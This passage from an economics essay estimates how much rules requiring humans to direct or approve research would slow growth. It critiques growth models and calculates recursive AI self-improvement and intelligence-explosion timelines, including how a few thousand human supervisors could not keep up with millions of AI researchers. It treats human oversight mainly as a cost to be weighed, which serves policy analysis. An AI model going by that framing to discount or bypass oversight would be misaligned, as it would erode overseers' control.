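Technology, A, would be the obvious measure for separating the two effects, because only research can raise it, but the published numbers for it are inconsistent. In the runs where agents make up more than 90 per cent of researchers, Sytsma puts technology in 2045 at about four times its starting level. He also says that TFP growth falls below its initial rate of 0.9 per cent around 2040 and recovers to 1.4 times that rate, or about 1.3 per cent, by 2045. Twenty years at 1.3 per cent would raise technology by less than 30 per cent, while quadrupling it in that time would require average growth of 7.2 per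 cent a year.

The research equation doesn't resolve the conflict. With technology at four times its starting level and b at 0.45, each researcher contributes a little over half as much growth as before. But where agents make up 90 per cent of researchers, research effort is at least ten times what people alone would supply, so TFP growth should be at least five times its initial rate, not 1.4 times. Averaging may explain part of the mismatch, because a few runs with very large values of A raise the average level of technology more than they raise the average growth rate.

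The difference matters for the acceleration penalty. A fourfold rise in technology would multiply output by about 2.5 on its own, so research would account for much of the increase. A rise of 30 per cent would multiply output by less than 1.2. TFP growth of 1.3 per cent would contribute less than one point to growth in 2045, and AI workers and the investment they make possible would have to supply nearly all of a lead of 15, 25 or 30 points. The report therefore can't show what share of its headline figure comes from research.

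### Three assumptions about research

Even within research, Tool World is an unusually strict form of human direction. At the top of the range, t is 0.9, so a researcher with AI does the work of 1.9 researchers without it. The speed-up would be the same if people always had to do at least 53 per cent of the work themselves. This is about as strict as letting AI only make suggestions, whereas even requiring people to approve each step could allow a fivefold speed-up.

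Sytsma bases the range for t on studies in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 to 60 per cent. That is a reasonable starting point for the tools people had when he wrote, but the model keeps t fixed until 2045, so the tools never improve even as hardware gets 96 per cent cheaper and agents multiply as a result. He notes that Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 points is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who put AI's contribution over a decade at 0.10 to 0.16 points. But Acemoglu was estimating what AI will be able to do, rather than the effect of a rule restricting its use. The model in effect compares a pessimist's view of AI in Tool World with an optimist's view in Agent World, whereas the acceleration penalty should compare two rules for the same technology.

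The choice of 0.45 for b works in the same direction. Sytsma attributes this value to Bloom and colleagues, but it is far below their figure of 3.4 for the US economy. They found values between 0.9 and 1.8 for listed firms, and above 2 for nearly all the crops they studied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 2.4, along with an exponent of 0.75 on research effort to allow for duplicated work. Together these have the same long-run effect as a b of 3.2.

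With b at 0.45, the 4.3 per cent annual growth in US research effort since the 1930s should have pushed TFP growth towards 9.6 per cent a year, but TFP growth averaged about 1.5 per cent. The model's forecast without any AI is also oddly high at this value, because human research effort growing 2.4 per cent a year would eventually sustain TFP growth of 5.3 per cent.

The next table shows how much this matters by 2045. It uses the research equation above, with TFP growth starting at 0.9 per cent and human research effort growing 2.4 per cent a year. These are worked examples, not results from the RAND simulations.

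| Research effort compared with people alone | Technology in 2045 if b is 0.45 (no AI = 1) | Technology in 2045 if b is 3.1 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times from 2025, the middle of the range for tools | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 5 times from 2025 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times by 2045, rising steadily | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 times by 2045, rising steadily | 13 | 2.2 |

Suppose one country keeps people in charge and multiplies their research effort by five, while another builds up to a hundredfold increase with autonomous AI researchers. By 2045, the second country's technology is 6.6 times as advanced as the first's if b is 0.45, and 1.6 times as advanced if b is 3.1. If the two countries have the same workers and machines, that lead makes the second country's output 3.4 times as high in the first case and 1.3 times as high in the second. The example slightly favors human-directed research by giving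 it the full fivefold gain at once. It is still a closer estimate of the acceleration penalty than the RAND comparison, because both countries can use AI freely outside the laboratory.

A low b also raises growth in Tool World if the tools are effective enough. With b at 0.45 and a fivefold gain for every researcher from 2025, Tool World would grow at about 4 per cent a year, close to Agent World's median of 4.6. So the gain that Sytsma reports for Tool World is small mainly because of the limit on t, not because of the need to keep people involved.

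His calibration may have shrunk that gain further. He chooses the constant c so that TFP growth in 2025 is 0.9 per cent, and says this growth includes whatever AI assistance researchers already have. That makes sense for tools already in use, but if the calibration includes all of t in the 2025 starting point, a higher t leads to a lower c and the tools add nothing to growth afterwards.

The published results suggest that the calibration absorbed part of the benefit. If it had absorbed none, tools that made researchers 50 per cent more productive would raise technology by 11 per cent by 2045 and output by about 7 per cent, even before any extra investment. Tool World's output is only 3 per cent higher than in the economy without AI, which is what a boost of about 22 per cent to researchers' productivity would produce. Only the simulation code could confirm the cause. Correcting the effect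 would add perhaps 0.2 percentage points to Tool World's growth, which is small next to Agent World's lead.

### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma asks how large Tool World's benefits not included in the model, such as safety and stability, would have to be to make up for the lost output. He doesn't try to estimate the danger of autonomous AI. He adds up each run's output from 2025 to 2045, discounting it by 8 per cent a year, and then compares the totals for the two worlds as a cautious planner would.

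The estimate accounts for the planner's caution by using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the planner considers as good as a gamble. An even chance of 10 or 40 has an average of 25, but a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a guaranteed 20 instead, and one with a risk aversion of 2 would accept 16. Agent World is also a gamble. A few runs are spectacular and many are only moderately better than Tool World, and a more cautious planner gives less weight to the spectacular ones.

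| Risk aversion | Benefits Tool World needs to match Agent World, in multiples of 2025 GDP | The same as an increase in Tool World's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10% |

The two columns agree because Tool World's output over the whole period, discounted at 8 per cent, is worth about 12 times 2025 GDP. Benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP would therefore justify choosing Tool World through 2045. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion. Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest, given what a catastrophe could cost. Sytsma also notes that Jones, who weighs growth directly against existential risk, found that even explosive growth may not justify extreme risks.

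The threshold can be expressed as a probability if autonomous AI either works as the model assumes or wipes out all output from the start. For the least cautious planner in the table, a 10 per cent chance of disaster would then cancel the gain. At a risk aversion of 1 or more, losing all output is infinitely bad in the formula, so any chance of it would cancel the gain. This calculation counts only output up to 2045 and gives no separate weight to the lives lost.

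The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. Most of Agent World's advantage comes in the 2040s, and at 8 per cent a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. If the two economies grew steadily at their median rates, the difference in their output would be worth about 2.7 times 2025 GDP at a discount rate of 8 per cent and 5.0 times at 3 per cent. Governments often use rates well below 8 per cent for long-term decisions, which would make the estimated loss from Tool World larger.

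Stopping in 2045 also keeps the figure down. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the growth gap continue for ever, which raises the threshold to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. His formula gives a finite answer only if the economy grows more slowly than the discount rate. Some Agent World runs are growing much faster than 8 per cent a year by 2045, and he doesn't explain how he treated them. Giving up agents costs the most in those runs, so the upper figure is doubtful.

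He also estimates the value of reaching the takeoff year one year sooner. He gives each year from takeoff onwards the output of the following year, then adds up the discounted gains. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the median gain is about 60 per cent of 2025 GDP, or roughly 5 per cent for each month. The gain ranges from 20 per cent of GDP at the 5th percentile to 380 per cent at the 95th. The most cautious planner would lose 1.2 times 2025 GDP by choosing Tool World, so he concludes that safety measures which delay takeoff by about two years would cost as much as that choice.

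That overstates the cost of delay. Moving next year's output forward also moves forward the ordinary growth that population and investment would have brought anyway. The same method would give a gain of about 20 per cent of GDP for an economy growing at a steady 2 per cent with no takeoff. Excluding ordinary growth, the median value of an earlier takeoff is nearer 40 per cent of GDP, and a delay would have to last about three years to cost 1.2 times GDP.

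For all these figures, Sytsma assumes that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, has been solved. He also leaves out unemployment, political backlash and any shortage of electricity. He therefore treats Agent World as an upper limit on the economic gains, and says that a real economy would probably mix tools and agents.

The model also leaves out rival countries. It follows one advanced economy under two sets of rules, so Tool World can't copy ideas or buy products from Agent World, and no other country competes with it for power. A single country that banned agents would therefore probably lose less output than the model implies. But it would face richer and possibly stronger rivals, a disadvantage that GDP doesn't measure.

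## When human bottlenecks make the penalty small

In most real projects, how much extra AI researchers add depends on what the human scientists and their laboratories are doing. A team that designs a vaccine in an afternoon still has to wait months to see whether the trial volunteers fall ill. Sytsma's research equation leaves out this dependence, so a thousand extra AI researchers always add the same amount of research effort. Keeping people in charge forgoes only the progress AI could have made without them, so removing them gains little if most research time goes to steps that AI can't speed up.

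### Research as a set of tasks

To put a number on this, economists divide research into tasks, such as reading earlier work, designing an experiment and running it. Suppose a laboratory has n equally important tasks and gets an amount e done on each. Its research effort is

S = [(e₁^θ + e₂^θ + … + eₙ^θ) ÷ n]^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. It differs from the elasticity of substitution between AI and researchers. For example, AI may replace people completely in designing molecules, but a laboratory still can't replace testing with more molecule design.

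Suppose a laboratory has two tasks, design and testing, at one unit each, and AI makes design 100 times as productive. If σ is 0.5, research effort rises from 1 to 1.98, and testing keeps it from rising above 2 however much design improves. If σ is one, effort rises to 10 and can keep growing without limit as design improves. If σ is 2, effort rises to 30, and would still be 25 if the laboratory stopped testing altogether. Hardly any science works that way, which is a good reason to expect σ to be below one.

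Now let AI take over every task except a share h and do its tasks instantly and for free, while the people move to the tasks that are left. With σ below one, research speeds up by a factor of

(1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of zero, this is the same 1/h limit that applied to approval hours. At higher elasticities, the limit is looser because plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work.

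The acceleration penalty is the speed-up without the rule divided by the speed-up with it. In the table below, the rule reserves a tenth of all tasks for people, mainly choosing questions and approving steps. AI could have done all of the reserved tasks.

| Share of tasks AI could do | Elasticity between tasks | Speed-up without the rule | Speed-up with the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 times |
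| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 27 | 10 | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 4 times |

Reserving another tenth of the work for people carries a small penalty when they already have to do half of it, and a large one when it doubles their share. These penalties are upper limits because they assume AI is free. If AI does each task at a tenth of the human cost, the penalty in the last row falls from 4 to 1.4.

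When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is above one, a laboratory can do less of the work reserved for humans and make up for it with more of the other tasks. With σ at 2 and AI able to do every task at a hundredth of the human cost, reserving a tenth of the tasks slows research by only about 10 per cent. But if the law requires human approval, the laboratory can't skip that step, even in a field where AI could have carried on without it, and the penalty can grow without limit.

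### What a laboratory could gain

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress as its machines improve. "Machines" covers everything from AI to microscopes. In his main examples, machines do half of the tasks and take a third of the spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. He allows AI to be far, even infinitely, better than people at individual tasks.

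Infinite productivity at only a few tasks speeds up research little. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of that work, and the rest still needed equipment such as particle accelerators and centrifuges, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast. If AI took over every human task without getting any better at the average task, progress would also be 2.25 times as fast. Large gains require AI to take over many human tasks and become much more productive. An infinitely productive AI that took over a quarter of today's human research tasks would make progress at most four times as fast, and one that took over 90 per cent would make it at most 225 times as fast.

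These limits imply very different penalties. Suppose a rule reserves a tenth of today's human tasks that AI could have taken over. The first limit then drops from 4 to 3.1, a 1.3-fold penalty, while the second drops from 225 to 56, a fourfold penalty.

But the second laboratory is still moving very fast. Jones calculates that a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over roughly half of the human tasks. If it takes over 80 per cent, machines need to become only about ten times as productive for that speed-up. A country that kept people on a fifth of their present research tasks could therefore still speed up research tenfold. It could face a large penalty relative to full autonomy and still do far better than today.

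The elasticity of 0.5 comes from 2019 work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ separately in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that θ was negative in every field, which means an elasticity below one, and about −1 in the median field. But they measured how the contributions of different people combine, not how people combine with machines, so the figure may not apply to AI-assisted research.

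Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. The comparison is persuasive about tools that do one thing, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can do most things, because in his model the speed-up depends far more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how well it does each one.

All his multiples also describe only the initial gain, part of which disappears as research gets harder. If b is 3.1, a permanent fourfold increase in research effort raises the long-run level of technology by about 56 per cent.

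### Weak links across the economy

The basic model for the whole economy comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and workers move to the tasks that are left. This gives steady growth because the number of workers stays the same while the amount of labour on each remaining task rises exponentially (Hoover Institution slides, 2025). People can keep earning two thirds of national income even as their tasks dwindle, because those tasks are scarce and everything else depends on them. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year is enough for income per person to grow 2 per cent a year.

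In this model, growth comes from handing tasks over to machines, so a permanent rule reserving some tasks for people would not affect growth for a long time. If people had to keep a tenth of the tasks forever, growth would continue until machines had the other nine tenths, and then it would stop.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, add improving machines to the model and fit it to US data, with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did all the work that software does now, infinitely well, US output would rise by less than 1 per cent, because software is only 2 per cent of the economy and everything else would be as scarce as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 2 per cent. If AI did all cognitive work, which is about a third of GDP, output would rise by 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 per cent at 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects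 of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) links a 19 per cent gain to half of all inputs, which would require an elasticity nearer 0.2.

These gains are smaller than Benjamin Jones's because Jones and Tonetti leave the rest of the economy unchanged. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory moves the money it saves to whatever is still scarce, which raises the gain from 1.5 times to 2.25 times. His assumption is better for research over several years, since a laboratory that no longer needs programmers can hire more technicians.

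Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is less reassuring about letting people keep their tasks. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent by 2023. If the division of tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in TFP since then would have been lost, even if machines had improved as fast as they did.

That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to judge which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, the measured advantage of machines over people nearly vanishes, and they give no figure for the loss in that case. An elasticity of 0.1 lowers the loss to 57 per cent. A freeze is also much more restrictive than human-directed research, which lets AI take over any task except directing the work.

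Their simulations of the future come closer to such a rule. In one version, machines eventually take over every task, while in another, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever. If automation continues at the pace of US private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and the two versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but in the other version it slows towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks.

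If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates much sooner, passing 6 per cent by 2030 and approaching 10 per cent by 2040. With full automation, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes anything real. Income stays finite if 3 per cent of tasks are left to people.

The model puts the penalty at roughly zero for decades under one set of assumptions, but makes it enormous within about 35 years under another. It uses a single automation process for factories and laboratories, so the 3 per cent covers both, and the model overstates the eventual penalty from a rule that applies only to research. The penalty may also arrive sooner than the model predicts, because people in the simulations keep the tasks that machines would have reached last, while a legal rule reserves choosing and approving whether or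 not they are hard to automate.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, treats the tasks that still need people as natural weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If he is right about how long people will be needed for these decisions, a rule keeping humans in charge of them wouldn't slow growth during that time, because it would only forbid what AI can't do yet.

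Another weak link lies between research and income. Benjamin Jones points out that an economy combines the progress of many fields, and that the slow ones hold back the total. Even if human direction greatly slowed software research, missing out on cheaper software would by itself reduce GDP by no more than about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. The total loss could be larger if better software also speeds up AI research. GDP would record little of the benefit from better health, though Conversable Economist suggests that longer healthy lives may matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

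### The case for explosive growth

Other economists argue that growth could explode if AI automates both production and research. Jones and Tonetti list several, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023. The argument is that growth hasn't exploded already because a richer economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. Once AI can do everyone's work, an economy can build workers too. More output then pays for more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, and no shortage of human workers slows the cycle.

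The arithmetic is simple when machines do everything. Suppose a country invests 20 per cent of its output, its machines are worth two and a half years of output, and 5 per cent of them wear out each year. Its stock of machines grows by

0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05 = 3 per cent a year

Under full automation, output needs only machines, so it grows at least as fast as the stock of machines. That rate is close to ordinary growth, so full automation alone doesn't cause explosive growth. But if machines become five times as productive, the same investment makes the stock grow 35 per cent a year. In an economy that still needs people for essential tasks, the extra machines would mostly sit idle.

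The pace of research determines when machines reach that point. If their productivity rises 4.1 per cent a year, the rate implied by Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, a fivefold improvement takes 40 years. If autonomous AI researchers raised the rate to 20 per cent, it would take nine years. In this example, a country with human-directed research still gets explosive growth, because AI can do all the work outside the laboratory, but about 30 years later.

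Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed model of the process. In it, a planner divides spending between AI and ordinary capital to maximise the long-run benefits of consumption. The computing power used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and the computing power used to run it determines how many "digital workers" do each one. Their output pays for more computing power and research on chips and software, which lets AI take over further tasks. Replacing labour across the economy can therefore raise growth well above what a fixed human workforce allows.

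GATE also includes bottlenecks. Tasks can be complements, new data centres and factories cost more if a country builds them quickly, and users can add limits on energy and land. But it leaves out all research that isn't about AI, so it can't show how much human direction would slow progress in medicine or materials science. In GATE, a rule requiring humans to direct research would reduce growth only by slowing progress in chips and software.

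Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint. But accepting weak links doesn't settle whether growth will explode. Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity of 0.3 in every run, and get an explosion or a slowdown depending on whether people keep the last 3 per cent of tasks. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

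The decisive assumption is whether and how soon AI takes over the last essential tasks. Charles Jones (2026) presented newer simulations in a talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth reaches 13 per cent in the fast case. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor dates that figure to 2040 but expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Both figures are little more than guesses about timing.

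Under a law requiring human-directed research, AI never takes over the last research tasks. The rule therefore slows growth only a little if the pessimists about automation are right, but a lot if the optimists are. Measuring the elasticity more carefully can't settle which group is right.

### Waiting for nature and waiting for approval

Nature imposes some bottlenecks. A cancer trial has to last long enough to show whether the disease returns, and a new reactor has to be built before anyone can test it. The rule adds another bottleneck, the time people take to choose and approve. If approval comes after the natural wait, it slows a project by a factor of

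1 + (time for approval ÷ time nature takes anyway)

The proportional delay from approvals is the approval time divided by the natural wait, so it shrinks as the natural wait grows. Suppose a drug needs six years of tests that AI can't shorten, and approvals take three months in all. The approvals extend the project from six years to six and a quarter, a delay of 4 per cent. If the tests took only one month, the same approvals would make the project four times as long.

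Whether drug research looks more like the first case or the second is disputed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the results of science for a long time. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who says that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Both could be right, because design is only part of drug development. But if AI shortened the trials as well, approval, now a minor delay, would become the main one.

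Other laws impose waits that would remain even if AI directed the research. An economist who wants to use confidential US census records has to get the project approved at the start and its results cleared at the end. Drug regulators decide when a company may sell a medicine. Such waits reduce the penalty in the same way as natural ones, at least until the law changes.

Human direction can still hold back research where natural bottlenecks exist, because choosing the right experiments matters more when they are slow and expensive. A company that can run ten trials in a decade will get one new drug if a tenth of its candidates work and two if a fifth do. If AI chose twice as well as people, ignoring its choices would halve the company's results, even if managers approved trials immediately. The rule lets people accept AI's suggestions, so the loss comes only from the good ones they reject.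 This loss would be largest in fields with long trials, where a calculation based on waiting time shows almost no penalty.

Agrawal and colleagues doubt that AI will soon choose so well. They divide science into generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and expect human judgment to remain indispensable in some of these stages, especially where data are scarce. They treat judgment as the ability that will be hardest for AI to match over about ten years. If they are right, the rule mostly reserves work that people would have kept anyway. Their model assumes this limit on AI, though, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgment.

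### How the penalty grows as AI learns the rest

As AI learns more tasks, the bottlenecks that kept the rule's penalty small disappear, leaving the ones the rule imposes. The next table again assumes that a tenth of all tasks are reserved for people and that the elasticity is 0.5. The middle column assumes that AI works for free, and the last column assumes that it does each task at a hundredth of the human cost.

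| Share of tasks AI could do | Penalty if AI is free | Penalty if AI costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 95% | 9 times | 2.6 times |
| 99% | 121 times | 3.3 times |
| 100% | No limit | 3.6 times |

The two columns start together and then diverge. At first, the tasks that only people can do are the main limit, so the cost of AI hardly matters. Later, AI's own cost limits the autonomous laboratory, so cheaper computing raises the penalty even after AI has learned every task. If AI costs a ten-thousandth as much as people do, the 3.6 in the last row becomes 119.

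With b at 3.1, a penalty that permanently divides research effort by 3.6 would leave technology about a third lower than without it. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the penalty keeps rising and the rule also lowers the growth rate.

Fields will reach the lower rows at different times. Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work. A single national figure for the penalty could therefore be small even if most of the penalty already fell on mathematicians and programmers.

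A government could keep the penalty from rising by reserving fewer tasks for people as AI becomes able to do more. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks for free, reserving a tenth of them slows research fourfold. When it can do 99 per cent, the slowdown stays fourfold only if the government reserves no more than 1 per cent. People might then approve whole research programmes instead of single experiments. They would make a tenth as many of the decisions, and the work would be much harder for them to follow.

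## The penalty inside AI research itself

An AI laboratory that invents a better training method gets better AI systems, which it can use to develop the next method, whereas inventing a better battery doesn't make a chemist work faster. If people have to direct the AI laboratory's work, each project takes longer, as it would in chemistry. Requiring human direction may also break the loop in which faster projects lead to still faster ones, so the acceleration penalty could be larger in AI research than in any other field.

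### From algorithms to capabilities and back

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. Research improves algorithms, so a laboratory needs less computing power to train a model to a given standard. If it needs half as much, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The laboratory can then train a more capable model on the same computers, and that model speeds up research on algorithms.

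They ask whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The amount of new progress that researchers make each year then changes in two ways. Better algorithms give researchers more to build on but leave fewer easy ideas, which together change yearly progress by d per cent. Better algorithms also raise AI capabilities by v per cent. Each extra per cent of capability adds u per cent to research effort, and each extra per cent of effort adds n per cent to yearly progress. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds one:

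d + n × u × v > 1

At exactly one, yearly progress rises in step with the level of technology, and growth stays constant. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, d is well below one. Rearranging the condition gives

[n ÷ (1 − d)] × u × v > 1

The bracketed term is r, the returns to research effort. The strength of the loop is therefore r multiplied by the response of research effort to capabilities and by the response of capabilities to algorithms.

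### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues set r to one because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and chips at the leading laboratories. They measure capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

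If r is one, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep the next doubling of efficiency from taking longer than the last. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent, or closer to 17 per cent if the gains compound. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Claude's score rose by 16 points over the same period, and 9 per cent compounded 16 times is a factor of four.

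Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, which is the top of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers, each point added only 4.4 per cent. Engineers' productivity also overstates research effort, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the return on each point has been rising. In a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

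The penalty could be substantial even if acceleration never becomes self-sustaining. At 9 per cent per point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, which is below the threshold, but in the long run it still multiplies the progress that outside inputs would produce by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3. If a rule halved the loop's strength, the multiplier would fall to 1.4 and algorithms would improve about 40 per cent more slowly.

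### Where the rule weakens the loop

Requiring humans to direct research mainly affects u, the response of research effort to AI capabilities. A better algorithm still produces a better model, but the requirement limits how much that model can add to research before the work has to wait for a person.

If people do a fixed share of the work while AI gets steadily faster at the rest, the penalty starts small and grows. In the earlier example, approving each step took 20 per cent of the work. In that case, each further 1 per cent increase in AI speed initially speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. Once AI does its part four times as fast, that gain is down to 0.5 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If people approve only whole projects, which took 2 per cent of the work, the gain doesn't fall to 0.5 per cent until AI is about 50 times as fast.

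If the reserved share and the number of people stay fixed, u eventually becomes too small to keep research accelerating. A human-directed laboratory can still speed up for a while, and its algorithms can keep improving after that, but each improvement speeds up research less than the one before.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, similarly distinguishes the gain that better AI could bring to research from the fraction of it that survives review, testing and deployment. If the possible gain is 1.5 times what self-amplification requires and half of it survives, the loop reaches only 0.75 times the requirement, and improvements shrink from one generation to the next. Burtsev doesn't assume that human participation lowers this fraction, because people who check and adopt AI's work efficiently can preserve most of the gain. The fraction falls when the volume of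 work outgrows what they can review.

### A tenfold pace in about 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research. The paper's 22 authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a laboratory can put a better model to work almost immediately, while new chips need factories that take years to build.

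Under full automation, AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to software quality, A. Progress then speeds up if r is above one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose 2025 estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. For the whole US economy, a b of 3.1 implies an r of only about 0.3.

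Chan and colleagues average the estimates into an equation with separate exponents for research effort and for how fast ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = c × (research effort)^1.40 × A^(−1.01)

With effort proportional to A, the growth rate rises with A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The pace becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace of software progress, and round up to nine doublings:

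4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Two months later, the equation gives infinite progress, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is impossible. The tenfold result also assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

To see what human direction would change, replace AI's research effort with the earlier formula for a project that needs a fixed share of human work, h:

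research effort = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ A)

AI still gets faster in step with A, but the number of people and the time they need for each piece of work stay the same. All three cases in the next table start at the same pace. The two human-directed cases are worked examples, not results from the paper.

| Who directs AI research | Human share of the work | Fastest pace (start = 1) | Pace after 17 months | Improvement in software after 17 months |
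|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | No limit in the equation | 10 | More than 360-fold |
| People approve each project | 2% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 40-fold |
| People approve each step | 20% | 1.03 | 0.7 | 8-fold |

With project approval, progress roughly doubles in speed over the first 14 months and then slows. With step approval, it hardly speeds up. Research effort can't rise above 50 times its starting level under project approval, or five times under step approval, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. The penalty therefore grows every month, even though the approval rule stays the same.

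The result depends heavily on how people can use their time. Suppose all current staff move to the reserved tasks, as in the earlier tables on bottlenecks, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. The limit on research effort under project approval then rises from 50 to 2,500, and progress peaks at almost ten times today's pace. Hiring more people would also raise the limit.

The autonomous case is uncertain too. An exponent of 1.40 on research effort means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Growth models usually cap this exponent at one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the exponent is one and r is unchanged, the tenfold pace takes 23 months to reach instead of 17.

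The estimates of r are also imprecise. In two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the 90 per cent interval extends below one, which would mean that progress slows down. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Other estimates vary widely too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report on the same question.

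The value of r also affects how close the current loop is to sustaining itself. If r is 1.9, the threshold falls from about 15 per cent per index point to about 8 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent would already exceed it.

### Twenty million researchers and a few thousand supervisors

The tenfold calculation starts from today's pace, but full automation might begin with a sudden jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. An AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

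Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 human researchers to supervise 20 million AI researchers. Each human would be responsible for 10,000 AI researchers and could spend less than three seconds a day on each one's work. If project approval takes 2 per cent of the work, the 2,000 humans could approve enough projects for only 100,000 researchers, or 0.5 per cent of the AI researchers. The rest would have to wait or do something that needs no approval.

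The laboratory may lose less than 99.5 per cent of its progress, because twenty million researchers would get in one another's way and would all need computing power for their experiments. The penalty depends on how much those other limits would slow them down anyway.

### Experiments, parallel work and training time

Researchers usually have to test new ideas for training models, and tests use computing power. Millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing computers if better thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, most of them would have to wait for chips to run their tests.

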